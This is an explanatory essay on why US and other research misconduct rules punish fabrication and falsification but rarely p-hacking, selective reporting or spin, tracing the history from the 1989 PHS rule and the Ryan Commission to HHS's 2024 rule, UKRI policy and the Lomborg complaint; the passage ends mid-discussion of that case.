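# Why research misconduct rules punish fabrication and falsification but rarely spin

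## What misconduct rules cover and what they leave out

Research misconduct is behaviour in research that official rules allow universities and funding agencies to investigate and punish. US rules cover three kinds: fabrication (making up data), falsification (distorting data) and plagiarism. After a finding of misconduct, an agency can bar the researcher from federal funding, require supervision of later work and seek to have the published record corrected.

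Researchers can also mislead readers in ways that are seldom punished. They can run many analyses and publish the one that worked, leave out a disappointing result, or describe a failed trial in hopeful language. Writers on research ethics usually call these questionable research practices, meaning practices they think damage research but that fall outside the definition of misconduct. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) instead uses the name "detrimental research practices" for many of them, on the grounds that some plainly violate the basic tenets of research.

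Misleading a reader may be a lesser wrong than inventing data, or it may be about as wrong but much harder to prove. Either could explain why the rules treat them differently.

### The federal definition

The current US wording dates from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000), which followed years of dispute over what to include. The policy covers federally funded research in every field, and each agency applies it through its own rules. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rules for biomedical and behavioural research. The latest version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), keeps the 2000 definitions of fabrication and falsification and applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. About 6,400 institutions come under the HHS rules, and they reported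 121 investigations in the 2023 reporting period.

The 2000 policy covers misconduct in proposing, performing or reviewing research and in reporting its results, so a false figure in a grant application counts as much as one in a journal.

Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The drafters revised this clause after public comment to make clear that it covers raw data as well as finished results. A false entry in a laboratory notebook counts as fabrication even if nobody publishes it.

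Falsification is defined more broadly than fabrication. It includes manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, and "changing or omitting data or results", if the research is then "not accurately represented in the research record". The record includes proposals, laboratory records, progress reports, abstracts, theses, talks and journal articles, and HHS has since added manuscripts and online content to its list of examples. An article can therefore misrepresent a study even when the laboratory notebooks are accurate.

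Plagiarism, the use of another person's ideas, processes, results or words without proper credit, misleads readers about who did the work but has little bearing on whether they can trust the findings.

The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that this exclusion doesn't add to what an institution must prove, so the institution need not disprove an honest mistake that no evidence suggests. It must weigh any such evidence that does exist. HHS proposed formal definitions of both terms in 2023 but dropped them after commenters objected that they added no clarity. Its Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, issued advice instead. *Honest Error* (2025) suggests that a committee facing many alleged errors ask whether most of them pushed the data towards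 the hypothesis, since innocent errors should shift the data in both directions. The guidance has no comparable test for a difference of opinion, and an author accused of overselling a result will usually call the conclusion a matter of opinion.

### What a finding requires

Fabrication or falsification leads to a misconduct finding only if it departs significantly from accepted practice, the researcher had a culpable state of mind, and the institution has sufficient proof.

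Accepted practice means the practice of the relevant research community. The Office of Science and Technology Policy noted that such practices may be unwritten and may vary between communities, and added that its policy does not endorse them. This element gives some protection to researchers whose bad habits are widespread. If half a field leaves out inconvenient outcomes, an accused researcher can argue that doing so is not a departure from accepted practice. HHS has since made that argument harder. Its 2024 rule measures accepted practice by the department's own regulations, by funders' requirements and by "commonly accepted professional codes or norms". A habit that breaks a profession's written code is therefore hard to defend as accepted practice, however common it is, though people can still dispute what counts as a norm.

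The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. HHS left these words undefined until 2024. Under its current rule, acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Recklessness, the least culpable of the three, means proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026) warns committees that a departure from accepted practice does not prove recklessness on its own. A failure to take enough care does not prove it either, unless the researcher knew of the risk in the circumstances. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) reports that only a few findings rest on recklessness alone.

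None of these three definitions mentions a wish to deceive, although the National Academies thought that a workable definition should cover acts "committed with the intent to mislead or deceive". So it is unclear whether a researcher who deliberately leaves out a result, believing this to be normal, has knowingly falsified the research or only knowingly omitted the result. A researcher is reckless only if the risk they ignore is one of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so an author who does not care whether a true but slanted sentence misleads people is not reckless in this sense.

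Committees usually infer a researcher's state of mind from circumstantial evidence. The Office of Research Integrity points them to emails, file metadata and successive versions of a manuscript. It also treats certain patterns as evidence of it, such as falsifications that all favour one hypothesis or a change that follows a referee's criticism.

The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the allegation is more likely true than not. Some commenters in 1999 wanted the stricter "clear and convincing" standard. The Office of Science and Technology Policy refused, arguing that most civil fraud cases use preponderance and that the public has even more at stake than the accused. The institution carries the burden of proof, but under the HHS rule, it counts as evidence of misconduct if a researcher destroys the relevant records after learning of an allegation, or claims to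 have them and refuses to produce them. Because the required degree of certainty is modest, if misleading reports are hard to prove, the difficulty must lie in what a panel has to establish.

### P-hacking, selective reporting and spin

In many studies, researchers judge their results by a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

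P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance, without disclosing how many were tried. *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) lists some common methods: removing outliers after seeing the data, merging or splitting groups, adding adjustments, testing subgroups, or moving the cut-off that separates "improved" from "not improved". *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as any measure that turns a non-significant p-value into a significant one.

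Bishop's *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019) uses a card trick to explain the problem with selective reporting. A magician claims to deal three of a kind by supernatural power and shows you a man holding that hand, which comes up by chance about once in 50 deals. You then learn that the magician tried the trick on 50 people. The man's cards are real, but they are no longer evidence of supernatural power.

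Selective reporting means publishing some outcomes or analyses and leaving out others because of what they show. It overlaps with p-hacking, since a p-hacker leaves out the analyses that failed. Outcome switching is a special case in which an article presents a different main outcome from the one registered in advance and does not mention the change.

Spin is wording or emphasis that makes results look stronger than they are, even when every reported number is correct. Boutron and Ravaud use the word more broadly, to include selective reporting and misdescribed methods, and call it a way to distort science "without actually lying". The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about misconduct rules because it isolates cases where all the numbers are reported and correct.

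### One trial, four write-ups

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo. The researchers registered one main outcome and ten secondary outcomes before they began. The main outcome gives p = 0.21, so the trial has not shown the effect it was designed to detect. One secondary outcome gives p = 0.03, and the other nine are not statistically significant. The one significant result is weak evidence, because if the drug were useless and the ten secondary outcomes were independent, at least one would give p < 0.05 about 40% of the time. The researchers could write up this trial in at least four misleading ways.

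| Write-up | What the article contains | Are the printed numbers true? | Under the 2000 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | Thirty patients who never existed bring the main outcome to p = 0.04 | No | Fabrication |
| Dropped patients | The analysis silently leaves out patients who did badly, which also gives p = 0.04 | Only for the patients who remain | Falsification |
| One outcome | The secondary outcome with p = 0.03 and no other | Yes | Falsification, if the omission misleads readers |
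| "Promising" | All eleven results, with a conclusion that the drug is promising | Yes | Neither |

These labels settle only whether the conduct fits the definition. The other elements of a finding still have to be met.

Invented patient records are the easy case for misconduct rules, partly because real patients leave other records that can contradict the invented ones. In *Research Misconduct & Detrimental Research Practices*, a training session for grant applicants, Valdez and Ambalavanar (2022) showed follow-up forms for a cancer trial patient dated as late as February 1990, although the patient's death certificate was from September 1987.

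Researchers can properly exclude a patient who never took the drug if they report doing so. The offence is dropping patients without saying so, in a way that misrepresents the research. *Questionable Research Practices in Analysis and Reporting*, a page on the Embassy of Good Science's research-ethics wiki, equates selective deletion after a first look at the results with falsification or fabrication, but not undisclosed deletion before any analysis. The federal definition has no such rule about timing and depends on whether the record still represents the research accurately.

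The article with one outcome omits results, and a reader will come away believing that a failed trial succeeded. It contains no false number, and many people would call it merely questionable. While the policy was in draft, commenters asked whether researchers may sometimes leave data out. The Office of Science and Technology Policy answered in the preamble that it did not mean to call accepted practices into question, but that omission is falsification "when it misleads the reader about the results of the research". The article seems to fit that description. The omission would not be hard to document, because anyone can compare the article with the trial's registration.

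P-hacking the main outcome would raise the same issue but leave less evidence. Suppose the researchers tried a dozen adjustments until one gave p = 0.04, and published only that one. The eleven discarded analyses are results too, and leaving them out misleads the reader. But no registry lists them, and unless someone kept the code or the output, a panel may never learn they existed.

The researchers in the last write-up did not make up, change or leave out anything, but their conclusion is still misleading because most readers will take "promising" to mean that the trial went well. Falsification requires manipulating, changing or omitting something, and choosing a favorable word does not count as any of these. The exclusion for differences of opinion protects the researchers further. An earlier definition, which the National Academies trace to a 1992 report, explicitly exempted differences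 of opinion about how to interpret data. The rule is less clear if the article reports all eleven results but its abstract mentions only the successful one. The abstract is part of the research record and leaves out results, so a panel could decide either way.

Some selective reporting is already misconduct on paper, although the rules are commonly summarised as treating fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as misconduct and selective reporting as only questionable. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2013), for example, lists undisclosed exclusion of outlying data among the questionable practices and labels it selective reporting. This summary may fairly describe what institutions usually pursue, but it oversimplifies the federal text. *Why reporting requires more than findings* (Christensen, Haugegaard and Jakobsen, 2026) argues that researchers who run many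 analyses and suppress the unfavourable ones may meet accepted definitions of falsification. Appalachian State University's *What is Research Misconduct?* gives "omitting or selectively reporting data" as an example of misconduct, under a definition somewhat wider than the federal one. When the National Academies sorted practices into classes, they put misleading use of statistics in the lesser class only if it "falls short of falsification", which implies that some of it is falsification. The clearest gap in the definition is the misleading interpretation of accurately reported results.

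### Two explanations and what they predict

The moral explanation is that the drafters drew the line where conduct becomes gravely wrong. Resnik and Hosseini describe an ethical continuum from full and honest reporting to fabrication, with p-hacking somewhere in the middle, whereas in law an act either is misconduct or is not. Ordinary intuition offers some support for the moral explanation. Bishop discusses an asymmetry between sins of omission and sins of commission, and many people feel that a liar is worse than someone who misleads with true statements. But *Criminalization of scientific misconduct* gives the example of a company or researcher who withholds evidence that a drug nearing approval has severe, possibly fatal, side effects. It is hard to see why that would be less wrong than inventing a few patients.

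The other explanation is that a fair panel would struggle to establish from evidence that someone broke a rule against spin. The National Academies wanted any definition of misconduct to have "clear and logically supportable boundaries", and they acknowledged that intent to deceive is often difficult to prove. To judge spin, a panel would first have to agree that a word such as "promising" misleads, and then work out why the author wrote it. Boutron and Ravaud consider it almost impossible to tell whether spin comes from poor statistical training, imitation of other papers, unconscious bias or a willingness to mislead. *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science* (2022) suggests that most researchers who engage in such practices do so unknowingly or think them acceptable.

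The explanations predict different things. If the rules exclude some practices because they are seen as less wrong, people should rate those practices as much less wrong than fabrication and falsification, and better proof should not change what the rules cover. If the rules exclude them because they are hard to adjudicate, the ratings can be close, and authorities should punish misleading reports once someone can prove them. Preregistration, a public and dated record of planned outcomes and analyses, should then make outcome switching easier to punish but do little about spin. Assessors who agree readily about invented data should also disagree about whether a conclusion misleads.

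Spin may go unpunished because it is a lesser wrong, because it is hard to prove, or partly for both reasons. The lack of punishment alone fits either explanation, so cases with good proof are more informative. Suppose an investigator looking into the fourth write-up finds an email in which the lead author tells a colleague to write "promising" so that nobody notices the main outcome failed. The email should greatly change how authorities respond if proof was the obstacle, but make little difference if misleading readers with true numbers is a lesser wrong.

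## Why the US definition was narrowed

From 1989 to 2005, the US Public Health Service defined misconduct more broadly than it does now. Its definition covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and other practices that "seriously deviate" from those scientists commonly accept. Officials could in principle have used that last clause against a researcher who p-hacked a trial or buried its main outcome. The clause's drafters, its critics and those who eventually dropped it recorded their reasons, which give some evidence of whether they thought misleading reports less wrong than fabrication or only harder to judge.

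### From "fraud" to "misconduct"

Congress held hearings on faked biomedical research in 1981. In 1985 it passed a law requiring institutions that sought Public Health Service money to review reports of "scientific fraud". Federal agencies soon replaced "fraud" with "misconduct". The Berkeley biologist Howard Schachman attributed the change to agency lawyers in *What Is Misconduct in Science?* (1993). To prove fraud, they would have had to show that a researcher intended to deceive and that people who relied on the research were harmed. The difficulty of proving fraud therefore led at first to broader rules.

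The Public Health Service's draft rule of 1988 listed "deception" alongside fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, which would have covered misleading reports directly. Officials deleted the word from the final rule, *Responsibilities of Awardee and Applicant Institutions* (1989), after some commenters pointed out that deception can be acceptable in some research. Psychologists, for example, sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment. This is no reason to let researchers deceive their readers, and officials could have met the objection by adding a few words. The deletion therefore looks more like a drafting accident than a moral judgment or a concern about proof.

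Other commenters wanted to remove the clause on practices that "seriously deviate". Officials kept it, saying it would cover serious misconduct that might not technically count as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. They also added an exclusion for honest error and honest differences in interpreting data.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, had adopted its own definition in 1987. It prohibited any "other serious deviation from accepted practices" in proposing, carrying out or reporting research. In *Misconduct*, a 1991 letter to researchers, NSF officials said that this wording covered less common offences that the research community would recognise as unacceptable, and that they did not intend to punish ordinary errors or referee technical disputes.

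Both agencies used accepted practice as their yardstick, so their clauses had the same weakness against common habits as the present rules.

### How the National Science Foundation used its clause

Few early NSF cases involved misleading reports of real data. The NSF Office of Inspector General received 75 cases between January 1989 and March 1991, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress*. Forty concerned plagiarism or other misuse of intellectual property, and seven concerned fabrication or falsification. The office said the rest varied widely and included false statements in grant proposals and tampering with other researchers' experiments.

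The clause did allow NSF to punish some false statements. In NSF's *Notice of Misconduct Determination* (1994), officials told a professor that several statements in a letter and in grant proposals were false. The professor blamed a former dean for many of them, but officials concluded that the professor either knew the statements were false or showed "reckless disregard for their truth". They were therefore willing to judge a researcher's attitude to the truth, at least when the statements were false.

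In an older case file that the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) has put online, researchers had altered data without reporting it. The office closed the case after a preliminary inquiry. It would have been more inclined to continue if it had expected an investigation to settle two questions to the scientific community's satisfaction: whether failing to report the alterations was a serious deviation from accepted practice, and whether the pattern of alterations supported the claim that nobody had acted with culpable intent.

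Adjudicability is how far a fair panel could establish from evidence that someone broke a rule. The office already had a clause broad enough to cover the conduct, but it still doubted that anyone could reach an authoritative verdict. It had other reasons for closing the case, but these doubts are direct evidence that adjudicability mattered.

### The dispute over sexual assault on research trips

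The best-known use of the NSF clause was in a case of sexual misconduct. In November 1989, the Inspector General's office received allegations against a biologist who ran a field site abroad where undergraduates took part in the research. The office found 16 incidents of sexual misconduct with students, many of which it considered sexual assaults. The biologist had threatened to blackball graduate students who reported him, and had manipulated access to the data and the computer used to analyse them to create opportunities for abuse.

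The office reasoned that these acts were an integral part of how he performed as a researcher and mentor, and so were a serious deviation from accepted research practices. It recommended barring him from federal grants for three years, and the NSF Director's office proposed five.

D. E. Buzzelli defended the clause in *Science* in 1993. According to the National Academies, officials in the Inspector General's office thought the case showed why NSF needed the clause. Buzzelli argued that this was "not essentially a sexual harassment case", although it centred on sexual offences. Schachman replied in the same journal, calling this a "preposterous and appalling" use of the definition. He thought the university should have dismissed the researcher and returned the grant money if the allegations were proven, but he did not consider the offence misconduct in science.

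Schachman's wider argument was about the limits of government power. A finding of misconduct could end a scientific career, so researchers had a right to know in advance what the rules prohibited. An open-ended clause might also deter pioneering research, which often departs from accepted practice. He warned that some countries had destroyed whole fields of science by punishing scientists whose papers departed from it.

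Schachman also wanted to separate "the crooks and the jerks", a distinction he credited to C. K. Gunsalus. He thought the government should punish crooks, while universities should deal with jerks through discussion and education. He left "selection of data" to the universities, together with incompetence, poor laboratory procedures and disputes over authorship. He didn't distinguish between careless selection and selection meant to mislead.

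Neither side defended the researcher's behaviour. They disagreed about which authority should punish it and what to call it, so their dispute is little evidence of how wrong either thought it was to mislead readers. NSF could have avoided the problem by limiting its clause to practices that make research reports misleading. This would have excluded sexual assault but could still have covered suppressing a trial outcome.

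### Two reasons in *Responsible Science*

In 1992, a 22-member panel convened by the National Academies published *Responsible Science*, which proposed limiting the definition of misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. That list later became central to US policy. The panel had separate reasons for rejecting the catch-all clause and for excluding questionable research practices.

It unanimously rejected the catch-all as vague. Members particularly feared that someone could bring a complaint against a scientist merely for using novel methods. This supports the adjudicability explanation, because a panel cannot fairly establish a breach of a rule if it is unclear what the rule prohibits. But the objection applies only to open-ended clauses, not to a specific rule such as one requiring researchers to report every outcome they registered.

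The panel excluded questionable practices because there was no "broad agreement as to the seriousness of these actions", nor any consensus on standards for them. Its examples included using inappropriate statistical methods to make findings look more significant, which resembles p-hacking, and presenting speculation as fact, which resembles spin. The panel sorted behaviour by how seriously it compromised the research process, and concluded that questionable practices did not directly damage that process.

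This is the clearest support in the record for the moral explanation, but it has weaknesses. A lack of agreement about whether a practice is serious does not show that people consider it minor. Investigators would also struggle to prove a violation without agreed standards, so this reason is partly about how hard cases are to adjudicate. The panel acknowledged that questionable practices can "affect scientific conclusions", which is hard to reconcile with its view that they do no direct damage. It also had little evidence about how much harm they did. Its review of empirical studies of research behaviour had yielded few significant insights, and it based many of its findings on informed judgment.

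The panel was also divided. Some members wanted the definition to include other acts that directly damaged research and were meant to deceive, such as "deceptive selection of data or statistical analysis". These members evidently thought that misleading people with real data could be as serious as falsifying it. The panel left the issue unresolved and recommended further discussion.

The panel's own definition of misconduct was narrower than today's. The panel defined falsification as "changing data or results", without mentioning omitting them, and excluded errors in selecting or analysing data. A researcher who published one favourable outcome and hid ten others would probably not have met the definition. The panel worried that the line between fabrication and "creative insight" might not be obvious when researchers use data selectively. It also thought intent was often too hard to establish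 to separate misconduct from lesser offences.

The panel knew that most confirmed cases of misconduct had involved plagiarism, even though fabrication and falsification got more publicity. The National Academies suggested that plagiarism might be easier for complainants to identify and for investigators to prove. If so, difficulty of proof was already affecting enforcement within the narrow definition.

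### The Ryan Commission's rule against misleading omissions

Congress then set up a Commission on Research Integrity, usually called the Ryan Commission after its chairman, the Harvard professor Kenneth Ryan. Its 1995 report proposed replacing fabrication, falsification and plagiarism with misappropriation, interference and misrepresentation. The report started from the principle that scientists should be "truthful and fair" when they conduct research and share results.

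The misrepresentation rule, which the National Academies reproduce, barred researchers from presenting a "material or significant falsehood" or omitting a fact so that what remained, taken as a whole, presented one. Either act broke the rule only if the researcher intended to deceive or acted in reckless disregard for the truth.

This rule would have covered much selective reporting, including the hypothetical drug-trial article that reported only its one significant secondary outcome. It would also have covered p-hacking, if investigators could learn of the discarded analyses.

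The proposal was far broader than the present definition, but it would have been less useful against spin. To find misconduct in the article that reported every outcome and called the drug "promising", a panel would have had to decide that the word itself was a significant falsehood. It was therefore unclear whether the proposal covered the hardest cases of misleading reporting.

The commission also partly addressed the problem of proving intent by accepting that investigators could infer an intention to deceive from reckless disregard for the truth. That test depends on whether the researcher cared if the report was true, which is not part of the current HHS definition of recklessness.

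Goodman's early account of the reaction, *Scientists Are Split Over Findings Of Research Integrity Commission*, reported that the definition was the most contentious part of the commission's report. The definition's opponents included the leaders of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology and of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences.

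The critics called the proposal "vague and open-ended" because it set out general principles followed by examples. This was a fair description of the opening part, which covered any "significant misbehavior" that risked corrupting the scientific record and gave a non-exhaustive list of examples. It fits the misrepresentation rule less well, because that rule specified an act, a state of mind and a threshold of significance. Critics who objected only to vagueness could have proposed keeping the examples as a complete list.

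Critics also objected that a rule against omitting facts might turn missing or mistaken citations into misconduct. The requirement of a significant falsehood would have excluded most of these, since one missing reference rarely makes a whole article false. But an author who hid a rival's earlier paper to claim a discovery might well have fallen under the rule. Some critics may not have wanted federal investigators to handle such disputes.

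The commission had anticipated the complaint about vagueness, arguing in its report that fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, as agencies then understood them, were "neither narrow nor precise". The 1989 Public Health Service rule did list the three terms without defining them, and the Office of Research Integrity's *Question and Answers* describes separate definitions as one of the changes in the later rule. The critics were therefore defending terms that had some of the same faults as the proposal. If vagueness had been the only problem, better drafting might have solved it in either case.

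The government adopted many of the commission's other recommendations but abandoned its definition.

### The argument over "omitting"

In April 1996, a White House council began work on a single definition of research misconduct for all federal agencies. The process took more than four and a half years and produced a policy of about three pages, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Clinton Administration Issues Final Research Misconduct Policy* (2000).

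The October 1999 draft had no catch-all clause, but its definition of falsification included "omitting" data. About 175 people attended a public meeting on the draft that November, and the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (1999) lists the word "omitting" among the concerns that commentators raised there. The speakers represented associations of universities and medical colleges and several scientific societies, but the newsletter does not attribute the objection to any of them.

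The Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the word "omitting", saying that only misleading omissions would count. The drafters could have satisfied the critics by returning to the 1992 panel's wording, "changing data or results". That they chose not to suggests they did not consider misleading omissions too minor to punish.

The 2000 definition treated omitted results more broadly than the panel's did, although people often describe it simply as a narrowing. The government had abandoned the Ryan Commission's definition, but the new wording on falsification covered some of the same conduct as the commission's rule on misleading omissions.

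| Text | Omitted results | Catch-all or open-ended wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service draft, 1988 | Not mentioned, but "deception" is | Yes |
| Public Health Service rule, 1989 | Not mentioned | Yes |
| *Responsible Science*, 1992 | Not mentioned; falsification means "changing" data or results | No |
| Ryan Commission, 1995 | Covered if the whole then presents a significant falsehood | Yes |
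| Federal policy, 2000 | Covered if the record is then inaccurate | No |

The drafters also changed the exclusion for differences of opinion. The 1999 draft protected "honest error or honest differences of opinion", and the final version dropped the second "honest". The Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that the word was redundant, so it presumably still meant to protect only sincere opinions. The exclusion would therefore not protect an author who calls a drug "promising" while privately believing that it failed, but a panel would still have to show that the author had fabricated or falsified something.

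The final policy also settled the dispute between Buzzelli and Schachman in Schachman's favour. It separates misconduct that affects the research record from other misconduct in research settings, such as sexual harassment, which universities and agencies can still punish under other rules. The Public Health Service removed its own catch-all clause when it adopted the new definition in 2005.

### The National Academies reconsider

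In their 2017 report *Fostering Integrity in Research*, the National Academies found no evidence that the old clause had discouraged innovative work. They also found no other controversial uses of it in the years after the sexual assault case. They concluded that there was reason to doubt some of the arguments against the clause.

They kept the narrow definition anyway. They wrote that nobody seemed to have particularly missed the clause, and that a single mishandled case under a broad rule could damage the credibility of the institutions involved. They cited Denmark's experience with the writer Bjørn Lomborg as a warning. Their argument is about whether institutions can apply a broad rule well, so it belongs with the adjudicability explanation.

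They judged the excluded practices much more harshly than the 1992 panel had. They thought the damage these practices were doing to research "might surpass" the damage from misconduct. Yet they classed misleading statistical analysis that falls short of falsification as detrimental, not as misconduct, and recommended that institutions and journals discourage it and in some cases take corrective action.

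That combination is hard to explain by supposing that the National Academies thought misleading statistics did little harm. A version of the moral explanation is still possible, because a practice can do more total damage than inventing data by being common, even if each instance is less wrong. Comparing total damage therefore weakens the 1992 panel's reasoning but does not settle how blameworthy an individual p-hacker is.

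### The 2024 rule and the 2025 executive order

When HHS revised its rules in 2024, it did not change the definition of falsification, and it dropped its proposed definitions of honest error and difference of opinion. A few commenters had wanted the honest error definition to mention good faith and intent and to include examples, but more wanted it deleted. Institutions must still record any potential evidence of honest error or difference of opinion in the report of their initial inquiry.

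HHS said it narrowed the definition of recklessness to make it easier to apply. Its proposed definition had referred to "acting" in general. Commenters asked for a clearer distinction between knowing and reckless conduct, and for examples separating careless supervision from reckless supervision. HHS responded by tying recklessness to the risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which leaves out true but slanted reports.

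In Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), President Trump criticized federal agencies for using scientific information "in a highly misleading manner", but the order's definition of scientific misconduct repeats the 2000 wording almost exactly.

Separate provisions of the order require federal employees to describe results consistently with the underlying analysis and to state how uncertain they are. An employee who called a failed trial "promising" without qualification could violate these duties without fabricating or falsifying anything. The order also directs agencies to require the same of their contractors where practicable. It does not impose these duties on university researchers merely because they hold federal grants.

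The order shows that a government can write a rule against spin, but it is weak evidence that anyone can apply one fairly. Each agency head must put a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the senior civil service in charge of evaluating alleged violations. This official may, but need not, consult scientific experts. The official can have the information corrected, and can refer an employee for discipline if the conduct also violates agency policy. Schachman's worry about officials using broad rules against scientists who irritate them has some force here.

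### Professional interests behind the stated reasons

Most of the organisations that argued for a narrow definition represented scientists or universities. They had a sincere concern about vague rules, and they also had an interest in limiting federal control. Under a wider definition, universities would have had to conduct and pay for more investigations, and more of their researchers would have faced penalties. Schachman was open about wanting to keep the government out of scientists' "styles" and "behavioral patterns". Others may have shared his view but preferred to talk about clarity.

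Public comments are a poor guide to such motives. A scientific society can easily call a proposed rule vague, but it would be awkward to admit that many of its members do what the rule would forbid. Agencies also summarise the comments they receive, so the published record often omits who made an objection and how strongly. In the 2024 rulemaking, HHS counted 171 distinct comments, from 123 institutions and 46 individuals. Another 83 commenters explicitly supported one institution's submission. No comparable organised group represented readers who had been misled by published research.

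Many universities used wording similar to the catch-all clause in their own policies, which is some evidence that vagueness was not their only objection to it. The National Academies cite a 2015 analysis of 189 universities, more than half of which had policies that went beyond the federal definition. Over 45% prohibited "other serious deviations", the kind of wording the 1992 panel had unanimously rejected. At least 10% prohibited other deception involving data manipulation.

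This suggests that who would enforce the clause mattered, as well as its content. Universities do not report investigations under these broader rules to federal agencies, and federal agencies do not review them. But the universities that adopted broad rules may not be the ones that fought the federal clause. Most of the broader policies date from after 2001, and they were more common among universities with the least research funding than among those with the most.

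## Cases and countries where misleading reports were pursued

Some countries and many universities define misconduct more broadly than the US federal government does. Authorities have occasionally used these definitions, or other laws, against people who misled readers with real data. The outcomes help show whether spin usually goes unpunished because it is hard to prove or because people consider it a lesser wrong.

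### The British category of misrepresentation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder of research, expects the organisations it funds to investigate six kinds of misconduct, including fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and misrepresentation. Under UKRI's *Policy on the governance of good research practice*, misrepresentation includes "suppression of relevant results or data" and presenting a flawed interpretation of data "knowingly, recklessly or by gross negligence".

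The British rule's wording on flawed interpretation covers spin. A panel could find misconduct in the hypothetical write-up that called a failed drug "promising" if its authors knew their interpretation was flawed or were grossly negligent about it. The rule resembles the Ryan Commission's abandoned proposal for the United States.

UKRI, a major funder, describes all six kinds as "entirely unacceptable types of research conduct" and distinguishes them from poor practices, which might only call for more training. It therefore doesn't regard a knowingly misleading interpretation as a minor offence.

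But the policy is hard to apply to selective reporting. It treats suppressing relevant results as misconduct but lists "selective publication of results" as only a poor or questionable practice. The difference may be intent, because UKRI says the questionable practices can happen inadvertently. The policy also exempts honest differences of interpretation, so a panel would still have to work out what the authors believed when they wrote "promising".

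Allegations of misrepresentation seem to be at least as common at British universities as allegations of fabrication or falsification. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review of annual statements on research integrity* (2025) counted the allegations that universities reported in their annual statements. Misrepresentation accounted for 17 of 181 allegations in 2022/23 and 32 of 228 in 2023/24. Bishop (2025), in *Review of annual statements on research integrity from U.K. institutions in 2023–2024*, found 25 allegations of fabrication or falsification in 117 statements.

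It is unclear how many misrepresentation allegations concern misleading reports. UKRI's misrepresentation category also includes false claims to authorship, undeclared financial interests, invented qualifications and duplicate publication, and disputes over authorship alone could account for many of the complaints. The UK Committee on Research Integrity doesn't give the number of misrepresentation allegations that universities upheld, but it describes a student who misrepresented findings and was involved with a paper mill, a business that produces fake articles for sale. Journals retracted the articles, and the student withdrew before graduating. Because a paper mill was involved, the case is a poor example of someone punished for misleading readers with real data.

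Organisations funded by UKRI told it of six formal investigations in the 2023–24 financial year (UKRI, 2025). None was labelled misrepresentation, although one covered several concerns and ended without a finding. Institutions had upheld only one allegation by then, which was of falsification. Britain has had a rule against spin for years, but these figures don't show anyone being punished for spin alone.

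### Codes in Europe and policies at American universities

The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which a federation of European academies last revised in 2023, is closer to the American approach. It reserves "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The Embassy of Good Science's *Research misconduct* explains that the code calls other damaging behaviour "unacceptable practices". Falsification includes omitting or suppressing results without justification. The unacceptable practices include misusing statistics to suggest significance, which describes p-hacking well. The code allows for sanctions against the most serious unacceptable practices.

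The European code is not law, and countries enforce their own rules differently. *National systems for handling cases on research misconduct* (2017), a survey by the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO), found that 53% of participating countries had legislation on misconduct. Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism were central to the definitions.

The Dutch code's rule on omission can be easier to apply than the US definition of misconduct. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code* quotes the code's instruction not to remove or change results "without explicit and proper justification", and breaking it counts as misconduct. An investigator can check whether an article gives a reason for leaving something out. Under the US definition, a panel must decide whether the omission made the record inaccurate, which may require arguing about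 what readers would have concluded. The Dutch rule doesn't help with spin, though, because authors can spin their results without removing anything.

Journal editors have favoured a wider definition of misconduct. A meeting in London organised by the *British Medical Journal* and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, produced a consensus statement. The statement, quoted in *Preventing fraud in biomedical research*, listed "misleading reporting" and the suppression of data alongside fabrication. The meeting could not punish anyone, so its participants did not have to say how they would prove a case.

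American universities with policies broader than the federal definition could use their extra clauses against p-hacking, and perhaps against spin. But there are no national figures on how often they do.

### The complaint against Bjørn Lomborg

Denmark once had one of the broadest definitions of scientific dishonesty. A 1998 government order defined it as conduct that falsified or distorted "the scientific message". Its examples included secretly discarding unwelcome results, deliberately misleading use of statistics and deliberately distorted interpretation. A national body, the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, heard complaints and could find someone dishonest only if it established that the person had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

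In 2001 Cambridge University Press published *The Skeptical Environmentalist* by Bjørn Lomborg, an associate professor of statistics at the University of Aarhus. Lomborg argued that people were living longer and better than ever, that fears about pollution and extinction were exaggerated, and that the huge sums planned for reducing global warming would be badly spent. The book had more than 500 pages and 2,930 notes, and several leading newspapers praised it.

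In early 2002, the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty received three complaints about Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, one from the biologist Kåre Fog. Together, the complainants accused Lomborg of almost every kind of misconduct listed in Denmark's 1998 order, from inventing data to distorting conclusions.

Much of the dispute was about selection and emphasis. Lomborg gave a range for the cost of climate policies but a single figure, $5 trillion, for the damage that climate change would do. In *Scientific American*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the single figure, writing that the articles Lomborg relied on allowed for anything from a benefit to a catastrophe. If Schneider was right, Lomborg gave readers a real estimate without its uncertainty, which could mislead them even though no number was invented.

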